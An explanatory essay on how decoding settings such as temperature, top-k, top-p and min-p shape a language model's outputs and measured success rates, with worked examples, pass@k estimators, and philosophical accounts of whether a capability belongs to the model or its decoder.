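# Decoding temperature and sampling settings as conditions for a language model's capabilities to show

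## How a language model's probabilities become text

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. A separate, much simpler program picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. This process is called decoding. Its settings, the best known of which is temperature, determine how random the picks are.

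Decoding settings can also determine whether a model's answer is right. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, tested Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on a problem from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The problem was to count the ways to arrange five blue plates, two red, two green and one orange around a circular table without putting the green ones next to each other. When the decoder always took the most likely next piece of text, the model counted 756 arrangements, subtracted the 168 with the green plates side by side and correctly answered 588. In six more runs with some randomness in the choice of each piece, the model got the answer wrong every time.

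A tester who used only the first setting would say the model can solve the plate problem, and one who used only the second would probably conclude that the problem is too hard for it. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a text on tutoring software, states that "Temperature therefore does not change what the model knows" and that it changes only how the decoder explores probabilities that are already there. That is true of the model's weights, which are set in training and stay the same under any decoding setting. But a tester sees text, which the model and the decoder produce together. So it is unclear whether a capability belongs to the model, to the probabilities it computes, or to the model together with a decoder. Part of the difficulty lies in what a decoder does, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

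### Scores, probabilities and temperature

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

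p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Here z_i is the score of token i, K is the size of the vocabulary and T is the temperature. The exponential makes all the numbers positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, because one token is exp(gap / T) times as likely as another. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling every gap.

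Take a vocabulary of just three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Changing the temperature changes how far A is ahead, but not the order of the tokens. A is about 54 times as likely as C at T = 0.5, and less than three times as likely at T = 2. As T grows without limit, the three probabilities approach one third each. At T = 1, the formula leaves the scores as they are. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible outputs at this temperature, with nothing cut off.

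As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to A. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding. Setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats a temperature of 0 as an instruction to decode greedily. Hydari and Iqbal point out that greedy decoding differs slightly from the limit of the formula when two tokens tie for the top score. The limit splits the probability evenly between them, while a greedy decoder typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary. Users cannot set the temperature for 33 of the 205 models catalogued in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026).

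### Drawing a token

Sampling is the alternative to greedy decoding. The decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and selects the token whose segment contains it. At T = 1, A covers the line up to 0.665, B from there to 0.910, and C the rest, so a draw of 0.8 selects B. At T = 0.5, A covers the line up to 0.867, so the same draw selects A.

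The random number used to draw each token comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same seed. This is why Hydari and Iqbal think it imprecise to call a model inherently stochastic. The model's computation is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, and greedy decoding uses no randomness. In practice, a provider's servers add some variation because they process requests in batches, and small numerical differences between batches can shift the probabilities before a token is drawn.

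Sampling from the full vocabulary has a weakness, and most decoders cut off part of the distribution to deal with it. The classic demonstration is by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, who had the model GPT-2 Large continue a news item about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts alive and looks for a highly probable whole, got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling without any cut-off drifted into gibberish. They blamed the tail of the distribution: tens of thousands of tokens, each very unlikely, that together receive more probability than they should. Over a long text this adds up. If bad tokens hold just 1% of the probability at every step, a text of 200 tokens avoids them all only 13% of the time. (Their evidence concerned open-ended prose from a 2019 model. It gives a reason to cut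 the tail, but it does not settle where to cut when a question has one right answer.)

Three truncation rules are common.

- **Top-k** keeps the k likeliest tokens. With k = 2, C drops out at every temperature.
- **Nucleus sampling**, or top-p, is the rule that Holtzman and colleagues proposed. It keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- **Min-p** keeps every token that is at least some fraction, p_min, as likely as the top token. It comes from *Turning Up the Heat* (2024).

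After the cut, the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. With top-p at 0.9 and T = 1, A and B together hold 0.910, which is enough to reach the threshold. The decoder therefore drops C and rescales A to 0.731 and B to 0.269.

Holtzman and colleagues argued that no single k in top-k sampling suits every position in a text. A small k throws out most of the good options where hundreds of nouns would do equally well, and a large k lets in unsuitable tokens where only one or two make sense. Rescaling then makes those unsuitable tokens more likely than they were before. In nucleus sampling, the number of tokens kept changes with the shape of the distribution.

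The set of tokens that min-p keeps also changes with temperature. Min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least p_min times that of the top token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with p_min at 0.1. If the top token has probability 0.8, other tokens need at least 0.08, but if the top token has only 0.05, they need just 0.005. In terms of scores, min-p keeps a token if its score is no more than T × ln(1 / p_min) below the top token's, which for p_min = 0.1 is about 2.3 times the temperature. C's score is 2 below A's, so min-p keeps C at T = 1 and removes it at T = 0.5. Top-p at 0.9 removed C even at T = 1.

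### The order of the steps

A decoder often applies several of these rules in sequence, and their order can affect the result. The usual order is temperature, top-k, top-p, and then the random draw. Luo and Chen (2026) describe this order in *DoubtLess*, as does the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who adds that libraries differ. Applying temperature before or after top-k makes no difference to which tokens are kept, because temperature doesn't change their ranking, but the order can matter for top-p because temperature changes the summed probabilities that top-p uses.

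One popular program, *llama-server*, which runs models on a user's own computer, uses the opposite order. According to its Debian manual page, it applies temperature last by default, after top-k, top-p and min-p. The same settings can therefore give different results in different programs. Suppose someone sets T = 2 and top-p = 0.9. If temperature comes first, A and B together hold only 0.813, so top-p keeps C, which has a probability of 0.186. If top-p comes first, it acts on the probabilities at T = 1 and removes C. Temperature then changes the probabilities of A and B to 0.622 and 0.378.

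Programs also differ in when they apply repetition penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, applies them before truncation and the draw, while the engine described in the documentation page *Sampling parameters* applies them after truncation.

By default, llama-server runs at temperature 0.80 with top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. A user who changes only the temperature, to 1, is still not sampling from the model's output distribution, because top-k, top-p and min-p truncate it.

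### From tokens to whole answers

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place:

P(y_1, y_2, …, y_n) = P(y_1) × P(y_2 given y_1) × … × P(y_n given y_1, …, y_(n−1))

The probability of a sequence of tokens shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. If the likeliest token has probability 0.45 at every step, the chance of sampling it ten times in a row is 0.45^10, or about 1 in 2,900. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this calculation to argue against the idea that sampling is just a softer form of greedy decoding. Almost every sampled text differs from the greedy output, usually from an early token, and the model then computes all later probabilities from different preceding text.

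Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.665 or B with probability 0.245. After A, three tokens are equally likely, while after B, a single token has probability 0.95. Each two-token text that begins with A then has a probability of 0.665 / 3, or 0.222, while the best one that begins with B has 0.245 × 0.95, or 0.233. Greedy decoding chooses A and so misses the more probable text. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say the main drawback of greedy search is that it can miss likely tokens that follow a less likely one. By contrast, sampling at T = 1 with no truncation produces each text with the probability given by the product formula.

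Many derivations of the plate problem end in the right answer, 588. The model's success rate on a question with a right answer is the total probability of all the texts that end correctly, under the decoding settings in use. Evaluators can't add up these probabilities directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible texts of just 20 tokens. They estimate the total by running the model many times and counting how often it answers correctly.

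### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the questions of a test. Each question contributes 0 or 1 under greedy decoding. Under sampling, it contributes a probability between 0 and 1, which evaluators estimate as the share of attempts that are correct.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P, all of them fail with probability (1 − P) to the power k, so that

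pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) uses this form. A question with P = 0.1 has a pass@10 of 0.65. Pass@k makes most sense where a computer can check each attempt, for example by running a program against its tests, because someone still has to find the good attempt among the bad ones. Greedy decoding gives the same text every time, so its pass@k equals its pass@1.

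The formula is applied to each question separately, and the results are then averaged. If a model always solves one of two questions and never solves the other, its average success rate and its pass@10 are both 0.5. Applying the formula to the average success rate would instead give a pass@10 of 0.999.

In practice P is unknown. Evaluators draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The standard estimator, in the form that Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, use, is

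pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With ten attempts, three of them correct, and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 0.533. It would be simpler to put the observed rate of 0.3 into the earlier formula, which gives 0.51, but that shortcut comes out too low on average. The estimator has no such bias, because every group of k recorded attempts is itself a fair trial of k attempts. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports the unbiased version, following an evaluation protocol that it credits to Chen and colleagues (2021).

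For the plate problem, n is 6 and c is 0, so every estimate is zero. But a model with a true success rate of 10% on a question would still fail six times in a row 53% of the time. The six wrong answers are therefore good evidence that sampling at that setting mostly fails on this problem, but rather weak evidence that it always fails.

### What training changes

Decoding settings act on the scores after the model has computed them, whereas training changes the weights that produce the scores. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to the actual next token in a huge body of mostly human-written text. Post-training then prepares the model for use. One form of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the developer uses a rule to reward some of the attempts, and the weights are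 adjusted to make similar attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, the rule can simply check the final answer.

A decoder also produces these attempts. Zhou and colleagues note that a problem contributes nothing to the training signal if none of the sampled attempts at it is correct. The decoding settings used during training therefore affect what the model learns.

A reasoning model has learned, often through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before its answer, including checks and corrections of earlier steps. The chain consists of ordinary tokens, which the decoder picks in the way described above. Luo and Chen ran the reasoning model Qwen3-32B on 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, at its recommended temperature of 0.6 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. The chains averaged 10,254 tokens, so a single answer typically depended on about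 ten thousand successive draws.

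## What the mathematics of decoding implies about success rates

Some facts about success rates follow from the softmax and product formulas alone. They hold for an idealized model that computes exactly the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text.

### The two ends of the temperature scale

Under greedy decoding, an idealized model writes the same text every time, so its success rate on any one question is either 0 or 1.

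At very high temperatures, all tokens are about equally likely, so the output is a random string of tokens and the success rate falls to chance. Chance is one in four if the tester allows only four answers, and practically zero if the model has to write out a solution.

This second limit assumes that the decoder applies temperature to the full vocabulary. If a program truncates first and applies temperature last, as llama-server does by default, raising the temperature only evens out the probabilities of the remaining tokens. If only one token remains, the program will select it at any temperature.

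At any temperature in between, without truncation, every token has a positive probability, and therefore so does every text. The success rate on a question is then strictly between 0 and 1, provided that at least one possible text is right and at least one is wrong. Greedy decoding is therefore either the best or the worst setting for any given question, because its success rate is either 1 or 0. When it fails, the best temperature is above zero. Qwen-2.5-3B solved the plate problem greedily, so no sampling setting could have had a higher success rate on it.

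Orly and colleagues call the success rate on one question, as a function of temperature, its temperature profile. The two limits fix only the ends of the profile, so in principle it could have several peaks in between, but nearly all the profiles they measured have only one. A profile with a single peak either starts at 1 and falls, or starts at 0, rises to its peak and then falls.

Sampling beats greedy decoding on a whole test if, on average, it gains more on the questions greedy decoding fails than it loses on the questions greedy decoding solves. Suppose greedy decoding solves 60 questions out of 100. At some higher temperature, the model succeeds 90% of the time on those 60 and 20% of the time on the other 40. It then solves 54 + 8 = 62 questions on average, two more than with greedy decoding. If its success rate on the other 40 were 10%, it would solve 58 on average, two fewer than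 with greedy decoding.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, as the earlier example with A and B showed, and this can lower its success rate. Suppose a model answers a question in two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are three equally likely endings, all wrong. After B there is only one ending, and it is right.

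Suppose a model gives the right answer probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers 0.2. The right answer is twice as likely as any other, but the wrong answers all start with the token A, so A has probability 0.6 as the first token. Greedy decoding therefore picks A and fails. Lowering the temperature makes A more likely, which lowers the success rate.

| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.40 |
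| T = 0.5 | 0.31 |
| T = 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Greedy | 0 |
| Whole-text probabilities to the power 2 | 0.57 |
| Whole-text probabilities to the power 4 | 0.84 |

Sampling at temperature T means raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results. At T = 0.5, this squares the probabilities of A and B, so B's probability becomes 0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.31. The last two rows use the power distribution, which comes from raising the probabilities of whole texts, rather than tokens, to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2, the right answer's probability is 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.57.

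The literature has several names for this contrast. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) calls the token-level version "local annealing" and the whole-text version "global annealing." *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) calls the token-level version "myopic," a term from earlier work.

Token-level temperature and the power distribution weight first tokens differently, and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call equating the two methods a common misconception. Their proof compares the weight that each method gives to a first token. Token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow the token, then raises the sum to a power. The power distribution raises the probability of each possible text to the power first, then adds up the results. Suppose token A has three possible endings, each giving a text with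 probability 0.2, and token B has one, giving a text with probability 0.4. With a power of 2, token-level temperature gives A a weight of (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36, while the power distribution gives it 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. Both methods give B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so only the power distribution favors B.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derived the exact size of the gap. Write α for the power, and compare the odds of A against B under the two methods:

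(odds under the power distribution) / (odds at temperature 1/α) = exp[(1 − α) × (H_A − H_B)]

H_A and H_B are the Rényi entropies of the endings that can follow tokens A and B. Rényi entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For endings with probabilities q_1, q_2 and so on, it equals ln(q_1^α + q_2^α + …) / (1 − α). This is ln 3 for A's three equally likely endings and 0 for B's single certain one. With α = 2, the factor exp((1 − α)(H_A − H_B)) is therefore exp(−ln 3), or one third. At T = 0.5 the odds of A against B are 0.36 to 0.16, or 2.25, and under the power distribution they are a third of that, 0.75.

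A decoder that looks only at the next token's probabilities has no access to H_A or H_B, so it cannot reproduce the power distribution in general. Computing that distribution exactly would require summing over every possible text. As the power grows, all the probability moves to the most likely text, and *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* notes that finding this text is NP-hard. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) therefore treats greedy decoding, low temperature and beam search as heuristics for finding likely whole answers. Approximate samplers for the power distribution exist, but they take much more computation than ordinary decoding.

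The power distribution does not necessarily give better answers. Suppose that the three endings after A are wordings of the right answer and that the ending after B is wrong. Each success rate p in the table then becomes 1 − p, so greedy decoding always succeeds, T = 0.5 succeeds with probability 0.69, and the fourth power succeeds with probability only 0.16. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power penalizes an answer that the model could word in many ways, and a long derivation can usually be worded in very many ways.

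Tomihari and Sato found that the effect of raising the power depends on the covariance between a text's correctness and the logarithm of its probability. When texts are graded only as right or wrong, raising the power a little increases the success rate exactly when the right texts have a higher average log-probability than the wrong ones. This is true in the first version of the example but not in the second. Which version a real question resembles depends on the model and the question, and can't be worked out by algebra.

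Raising token-level temperature always spreads out the probabilities of a single token, but it can make whole texts more predictable. Mattei and Loureiro constructed an example with a toy model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is again 1 with probability 0.51, but after a 0 it is 1 with probability only 0.01.

The Shannon entropy of this model's texts, the usual measure of their unpredictability, is 1.077 at T = 0.1, 1.053 at T = 0.5 and 1.074 at T = 1. At T = 0.1, about 60% of texts start with a 1, after which the second token is hard to predict. At T = 0.5 only 52% do, and the rest start with a 0, after which the second token is almost certain. The dip is small, the model is artificial, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether anything similar matters in real language models. Still, the dip undermines the common assumption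 that a higher temperature always makes answers more varied.

### One attempt or a hundred

For a single question, the temperature that is best for one attempt is also best for a hundred, because pass@k rises whenever P, the success rate of a single attempt, rises. The familiar advice to use a low temperature for one attempt and a higher one for many relies on the assumption above and is wrong for a single question.

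The number of attempts starts to matter when the same temperature is used for several questions. For example, a low temperature might work better on an easy question and a high temperature on a hard one.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, one attempt | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hard question, one attempt | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Average pass@2 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
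| Average pass@100 | 0.55 | 0.997 |

With one attempt, the low temperature gives the higher average success rate because it does better on the easy question. With a hundred, the model is practically certain to solve the easy question at either temperature, so only the hard one can make a difference. A hundred attempts solve the hard question 9.5% of the time at the low temperature and 99.4% of the time at the high temperature. The high temperature is already ahead at two attempts, but making one attempt at each temperature is better still, with an average success rate of 0.510.

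Orly and colleagues turned this into a general rule. They define a question's hardness as the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success, or −1 / ln(1 − P). The hard question has a hardness of about 20 at the high temperature and about 1,000 at the low one. They showed that, for a budget of k attempts, an extra attempt raises the chance of success most on questions of hardness k. It adds about a quarter as much on a question ten times harder, and about a thousandth as much on one ten times easier. The best temperature for a budget of k attempts is therefore mostly the one that suits questions with a hardness near k. If the best temperature is higher for harder questions, the best shared temperature rises with k, but whether it is higher has to be tested empirically.

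Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They looked for the decoder with the highest pass@k, given a minimum amount of randomness and a maximum amount of implausible text. When both limits are fixed, the best decoder doesn't depend on k, for the same reason as with a single question. The best temperature rises with k in their theorem because they also let the minimum randomness grow with k, according to a rule they chose. The two-question example doesn't need such a rule, and it seems the more convincing explanation for a test that mixes easy and hard questions.

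Averages can also hide the effect of temperature altogether. Here are two more questions, with made-up success rates at three temperatures.

| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second question | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average pass@10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.997 |

Temperature changed the success rate on both questions and doubled the share that the model solves in ten attempts. A tester who looked only at average pass@1 would miss both effects, because that average stayed the same. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when all the questions have the same success rate. It is lowest when the model always solves some questions and never solves the rest, which is the pattern greedy decoding always produces.

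Comparisons with greedy decoding always involve some cancellation of this kind. Once the temperature rises above zero, the success rate falls below 100% on every question that greedy decoding solved and rises above zero on every question that it missed. If the average stays the same, the gains and losses have balanced out, but a tester can't tell from the average whether they were tiny or large.

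### Unlikely and impossible

In the softmax formula, lowering the temperature can make a token arbitrarily unlikely but never impossible, because an exponential is always positive. (In practice, computers can round the probability to zero. At T = 0.01, a token whose score is 2 below the top gets a weight of exp(−200), which is zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic.) Without truncation, pass@k therefore approaches 1 as k grows on any question with a right answer. The same is true of a program that picks tokens uniformly at random, so a model's skill should be judged by how many attempts it needs rather than by whether it can produce the right answer at some positive temperature.

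Truncation can make a text impossible to generate, because the decoder never draws a token it has cut. In the earlier question, where the right answer starts with B, a single attempt at T = 0.25 succeeds only 16% of the time, but ten attempts include at least one success about 84% of the time. With T = 1 and top-p at 0.5, A alone reaches the threshold and the decoder discards B, so the model fails however many attempts it gets.

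Temperature and top-p can also combine to exclude the right answer, B. With top-p at 0.8 and T = 1, B stays in the kept set because A's probability of 0.6 is below the threshold. If the user lowers the temperature to 0.25 and the program applies temperature first, A's probability rises to 0.84 and B is removed. Without top-p, the lower temperature would only have made B less likely. In a long chain of thought, a single token outside the kept set is enough to rule out a particular derivation, although the model may still reach the same answer in other words.

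Truncation can prevent some outputs from ever appearing, and users can detect this without access to the model's internals. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the result of rolling a twenty-sided die, and it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. From this and similar prompts, they estimated that ChatGPT used top-p at about 0.81. They could not check the estimate, and they acknowledged that missing outputs can have other causes, such as unusual probabilities in the model itself.

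### Moving the temperature into the weights

Temperature can also be built into the model's weights. In its last step, a language model turns an internal vector h, which encodes the text so far, into a score for each token. The output layer holds a list of weights w_i for each token, and the token's score is the dot product z_i = w_i · h. Dividing all the weights in this layer by T changes the scores to (w_i / T) · h = z_i / T, which are the numbers the softmax formula uses at temperature T. If the layer also adds a constant to each score, the constants must be divided by T too.

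Dividing a model's output weights by T produces a second model that, at temperature 1, assigns every text the same probability as the original does at temperature T. For example, doubling the output weights produces a model whose every success rate and pass@k at temperature 1 is the same as the original's at temperature 0.5.

*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) uses the same equivalence in training experiments on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later learns to handle new cases. Larger weights changed the length of the delay. Dividing the scores by a suitable temperature, while leaving the weights large, returned the delay to its original value. The size of the weights had affected the delay by setting the size of the scores.

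This makes it hard to treat temperature as obviously external, as the text on tutoring software quoted earlier does. The change to the output layer produces the same difference in behavior through the weights. If a model solves a problem at T = 0.5 but not at T = 1, we could equally describe it as two models run at T = 1, only one of which solves the problem. No test of the outputs could decide between these descriptions. Ippolito and colleagues noted a version of this problem when they wrote that a system whose outputs match no known model may be running an unknown model or a known one at a different temperature.

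Many models use the same table of weights to read tokens in and to score them at the end. Dividing this table by T would also change how the model reads its input, and so change h. Storing two copies of the table and dividing only the one that produces the scores avoids this problem. Finite weights can't reproduce greedy decoding exactly, but large enough weights come arbitrarily close.

Truncation is the more serious obstacle. If the decoder applies temperature before truncating, the altered model at T = 1 gives the same results as the original model at its original temperature. If the decoder truncates first, the results can differ, because top-p and min-p act on probabilities that already include the temperature in the altered model. In the earlier three-token example, with T = 2 and top-p at 0.9, a decoder that truncates first would keep C with the altered model but drop it with the original.

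Truncation cannot be built into the output layer, because it sets some tokens' probabilities to zero and finite scores never do. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) points out that greedy decoding, top-k, top-p and temperature are all equivalent to plain sampling from an adjusted distribution. One can therefore always count the adjustment as part of the system, but an ordinary set of weights can reproduce it exactly only for temperature.

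Changing the temperature is less powerful than training. Dividing by T scales all the scores by the same factor, whereas training can change each score differently for each input. Temperature also never changes which token ranks first, so the greedy choice stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro proved that it is the only linear transformation of the scores with this property, apart from adding the same amount to every score, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

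*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared changing the temperature with further training, measuring how many of a model's answers were valid and how well they fitted a target distribution. None of the seven temperatures tested on 36 prompts, ranging from 0.5 to 5, matched the combination of validity and fit that further training achieved. For Qwen3-14B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the distance from the target distribution only from 0.246 to 0.209.

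A system's behavior can come partly from a setting and partly from its weights. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to imitate their own power distribution. In that distribution, the probability of each next token is proportional to its ordinary probability at temperature 1/α times a look-ahead factor that depends on what could follow the token. In the example with A and B and a power of 2, the look-ahead factor is 1/3 for A and 1 for B. Talwar and colleagues left the first factor to the temperature setting and trained a small set of additional weights to supply only the look-ahead factor. They could have built the temperature into the weights as well and gotten the same outputs.

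*The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) presents a different way to build the settings into the system. Its system, AutoDeco, predicts a temperature and a top-p value for each token, so the user doesn't have to choose them. The original model's weights stay frozen while added components learn to make the predictions. Testing AutoDeco as a complete system therefore also tests its choice of temperature.

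## Whose capability it is: philosophical accounts

A developer can build a temperature into a model's weights, so the mathematics doesn't determine whether temperature is part of the model or part of its surroundings. Philosophers have a similar problem with objects and people. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and in one sense a tennis player can serve even when miles from any court.

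### Masks, mimics and weak spots

A disposition is a property, such as fragility, defined by what its bearer would do in certain circumstances. Those circumstances, such as being struck, are the disposition's stimulus conditions, and what the bearer then does, such as breaking, is the disposition's manifestation. On the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck.

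A glass packed in styrofoam is a counterexample, because it is fragile but would survive the blow. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's fragility, meaning that it stops the blow from breaking the glass without changing the glass itself. If a model's capabilities belong to its weights, an unsuitable decoding setting masks them in the same way.

The theory also attributes dispositions to things that lack them. David Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam, who tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. The dish would break if struck, but only because of the Hater, so it mimics fragility without being fragile. A decoder could similarly make a language model appear capable by producing right answers to which the model contributes little.

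The encyclopedia entry describes replies by Choi and Gundersen, who don't accept masks as counterexamples. They hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. By the same reasoning, Qwen-2.5-3B would lack the ability to solve the plate problem and have only the ability to solve it with greedy decoding. One objection is that two glasses that are exactly alike inside could then have different dispositions just because one is in a box.

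Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he hasn't lost the ability. His competence stays the same while his performance varies with the light, a distinction that cognitive scientists take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes a related distinction between general and specific abilities. A tennis player has the general ability to serve wherever she is, but she has the specific ability only when she stands at the service line with a racket and a ball.

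Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argued that how a thing would behave in one circumstance is never enough to establish that it has a disposition, however carefully that circumstance is described. They imagined a sturdy concrete block that has a single weak spot and would break if it landed on one corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. Nobody would call that block fragile. They proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would show it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This also allows for degrees, since one glass can break in more cases than another.

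Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, pointed out that chance makes this harder. Suppose an object has a 99% chance of breaking however one drops it. No way of dropping it is certain to break it, so the proportion of such ways is zero, although the object is obviously fragile. Vetter's solution is to count each complete course of events, including how the chances turned out, as a separate case.

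For a sampled language model, a complete case in this sense would be an input, a decoding setting and a particular series of random numbers. The success rate at a given setting is the share of these series that lead to a right answer, a natural measure of the disposition's strength. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek calls a disposition minkish if a thing has it but might not display it when triggered, and practically all of a model's capabilities are minkish under sampling.

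The proportion of cases in which a model succeeds is much harder to define across settings than across random numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Manley and Wasserman's proposal on the grounds that there is no obvious way to compare the sizes of infinite sets of cases, and temperature is a good example. A model that solves a problem at every temperature below 0.5 and at none above succeeds over one third of the range from T = 0.25 to T = 1. But the softmax formula could just as well use 1/T, which runs from 4 to 1 over the same range, and measured that way the model succeeds over two thirds of it.

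### Harding and Sharadin's account

The philosophical literature mostly reserves the word "ability" for agents. Harding and Sharadin apply its tools to language models without deciding whether models are agents. They define the model as the function that takes in a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. They treat everything else in a test, apart from the question, as a background condition: the prompt, the program that splits text into tokens, the temperature, the sampling rule, the random seed, and any filter on the output.

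Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a convention. They suggest that a good boundary includes a feature to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in all their tests of the model. Evaluators vary temperature and sampling rules, so under this rule these are not part of the model. Harding and Sharadin also exclude the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because researchers have raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles by changing it. They admit that this may seem strange, since a model trains with only one tokenizer. If a developer chains many calls to a model together in a complicated way, Harding and Sharadin would call the result a new model.

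This "fixed point" rule makes the boundary depend on what evaluators happen to do. If they all agreed to decode greedily, greedy decoding would become part of every model, even though no weights had changed. Settings that a provider locks would also count as part of the model, at least for tests of that product. Harding and Sharadin can accept both results because they think the best boundary is whichever is most useful for evaluation. But then the rule only describes a way of speaking that suits current practice, and it can't show that a capability really belongs to the scoring function.

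They then build their definition of a capability by correcting simpler ones. One correct answer under one set of conditions proves little, because the model might have been lucky. Their example is UNIFORM, a program that picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely. It could produce any answer that a language model has given, but it has almost no capabilities. So a capability requires reliable success over many questions.

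Harding and Sharadin use the name "orthodox analysis" for the view that a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds. They believe most people in machine learning take this view for granted. It doesn't require reliable success under any particular set of conditions, because those conditions might mask the capability. So failures at T = 1 don't count against a model that reliably succeeds with greedy decoding.

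They object to the orthodox analysis because reliable success can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34, the answer 57 is no evidence that the model can add. A real case is BERT, an early language model from Google that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Much of its score came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples that researchers built to defeat those rules.

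Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained as directed at the task. They describe this as the model succeeding when it "tries," without claiming that it has intentions. To test for trying, they suggest altering the question. The output should change if the alteration matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't.

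In the plate problem, adding a sixth blue plate raises the right answer from 588 to 1,008, while replacing the plates with cups leaves it at 588. A model that answered 588 to the original and both variants would probably be repeating something it had memorized. Even correct answers to all three would show only that the model was trying. To show that it can solve counting problems, it would have to succeed on most of those it tried, under at least one setting. Qwen-2.5-3B's single success under greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence of a capability.

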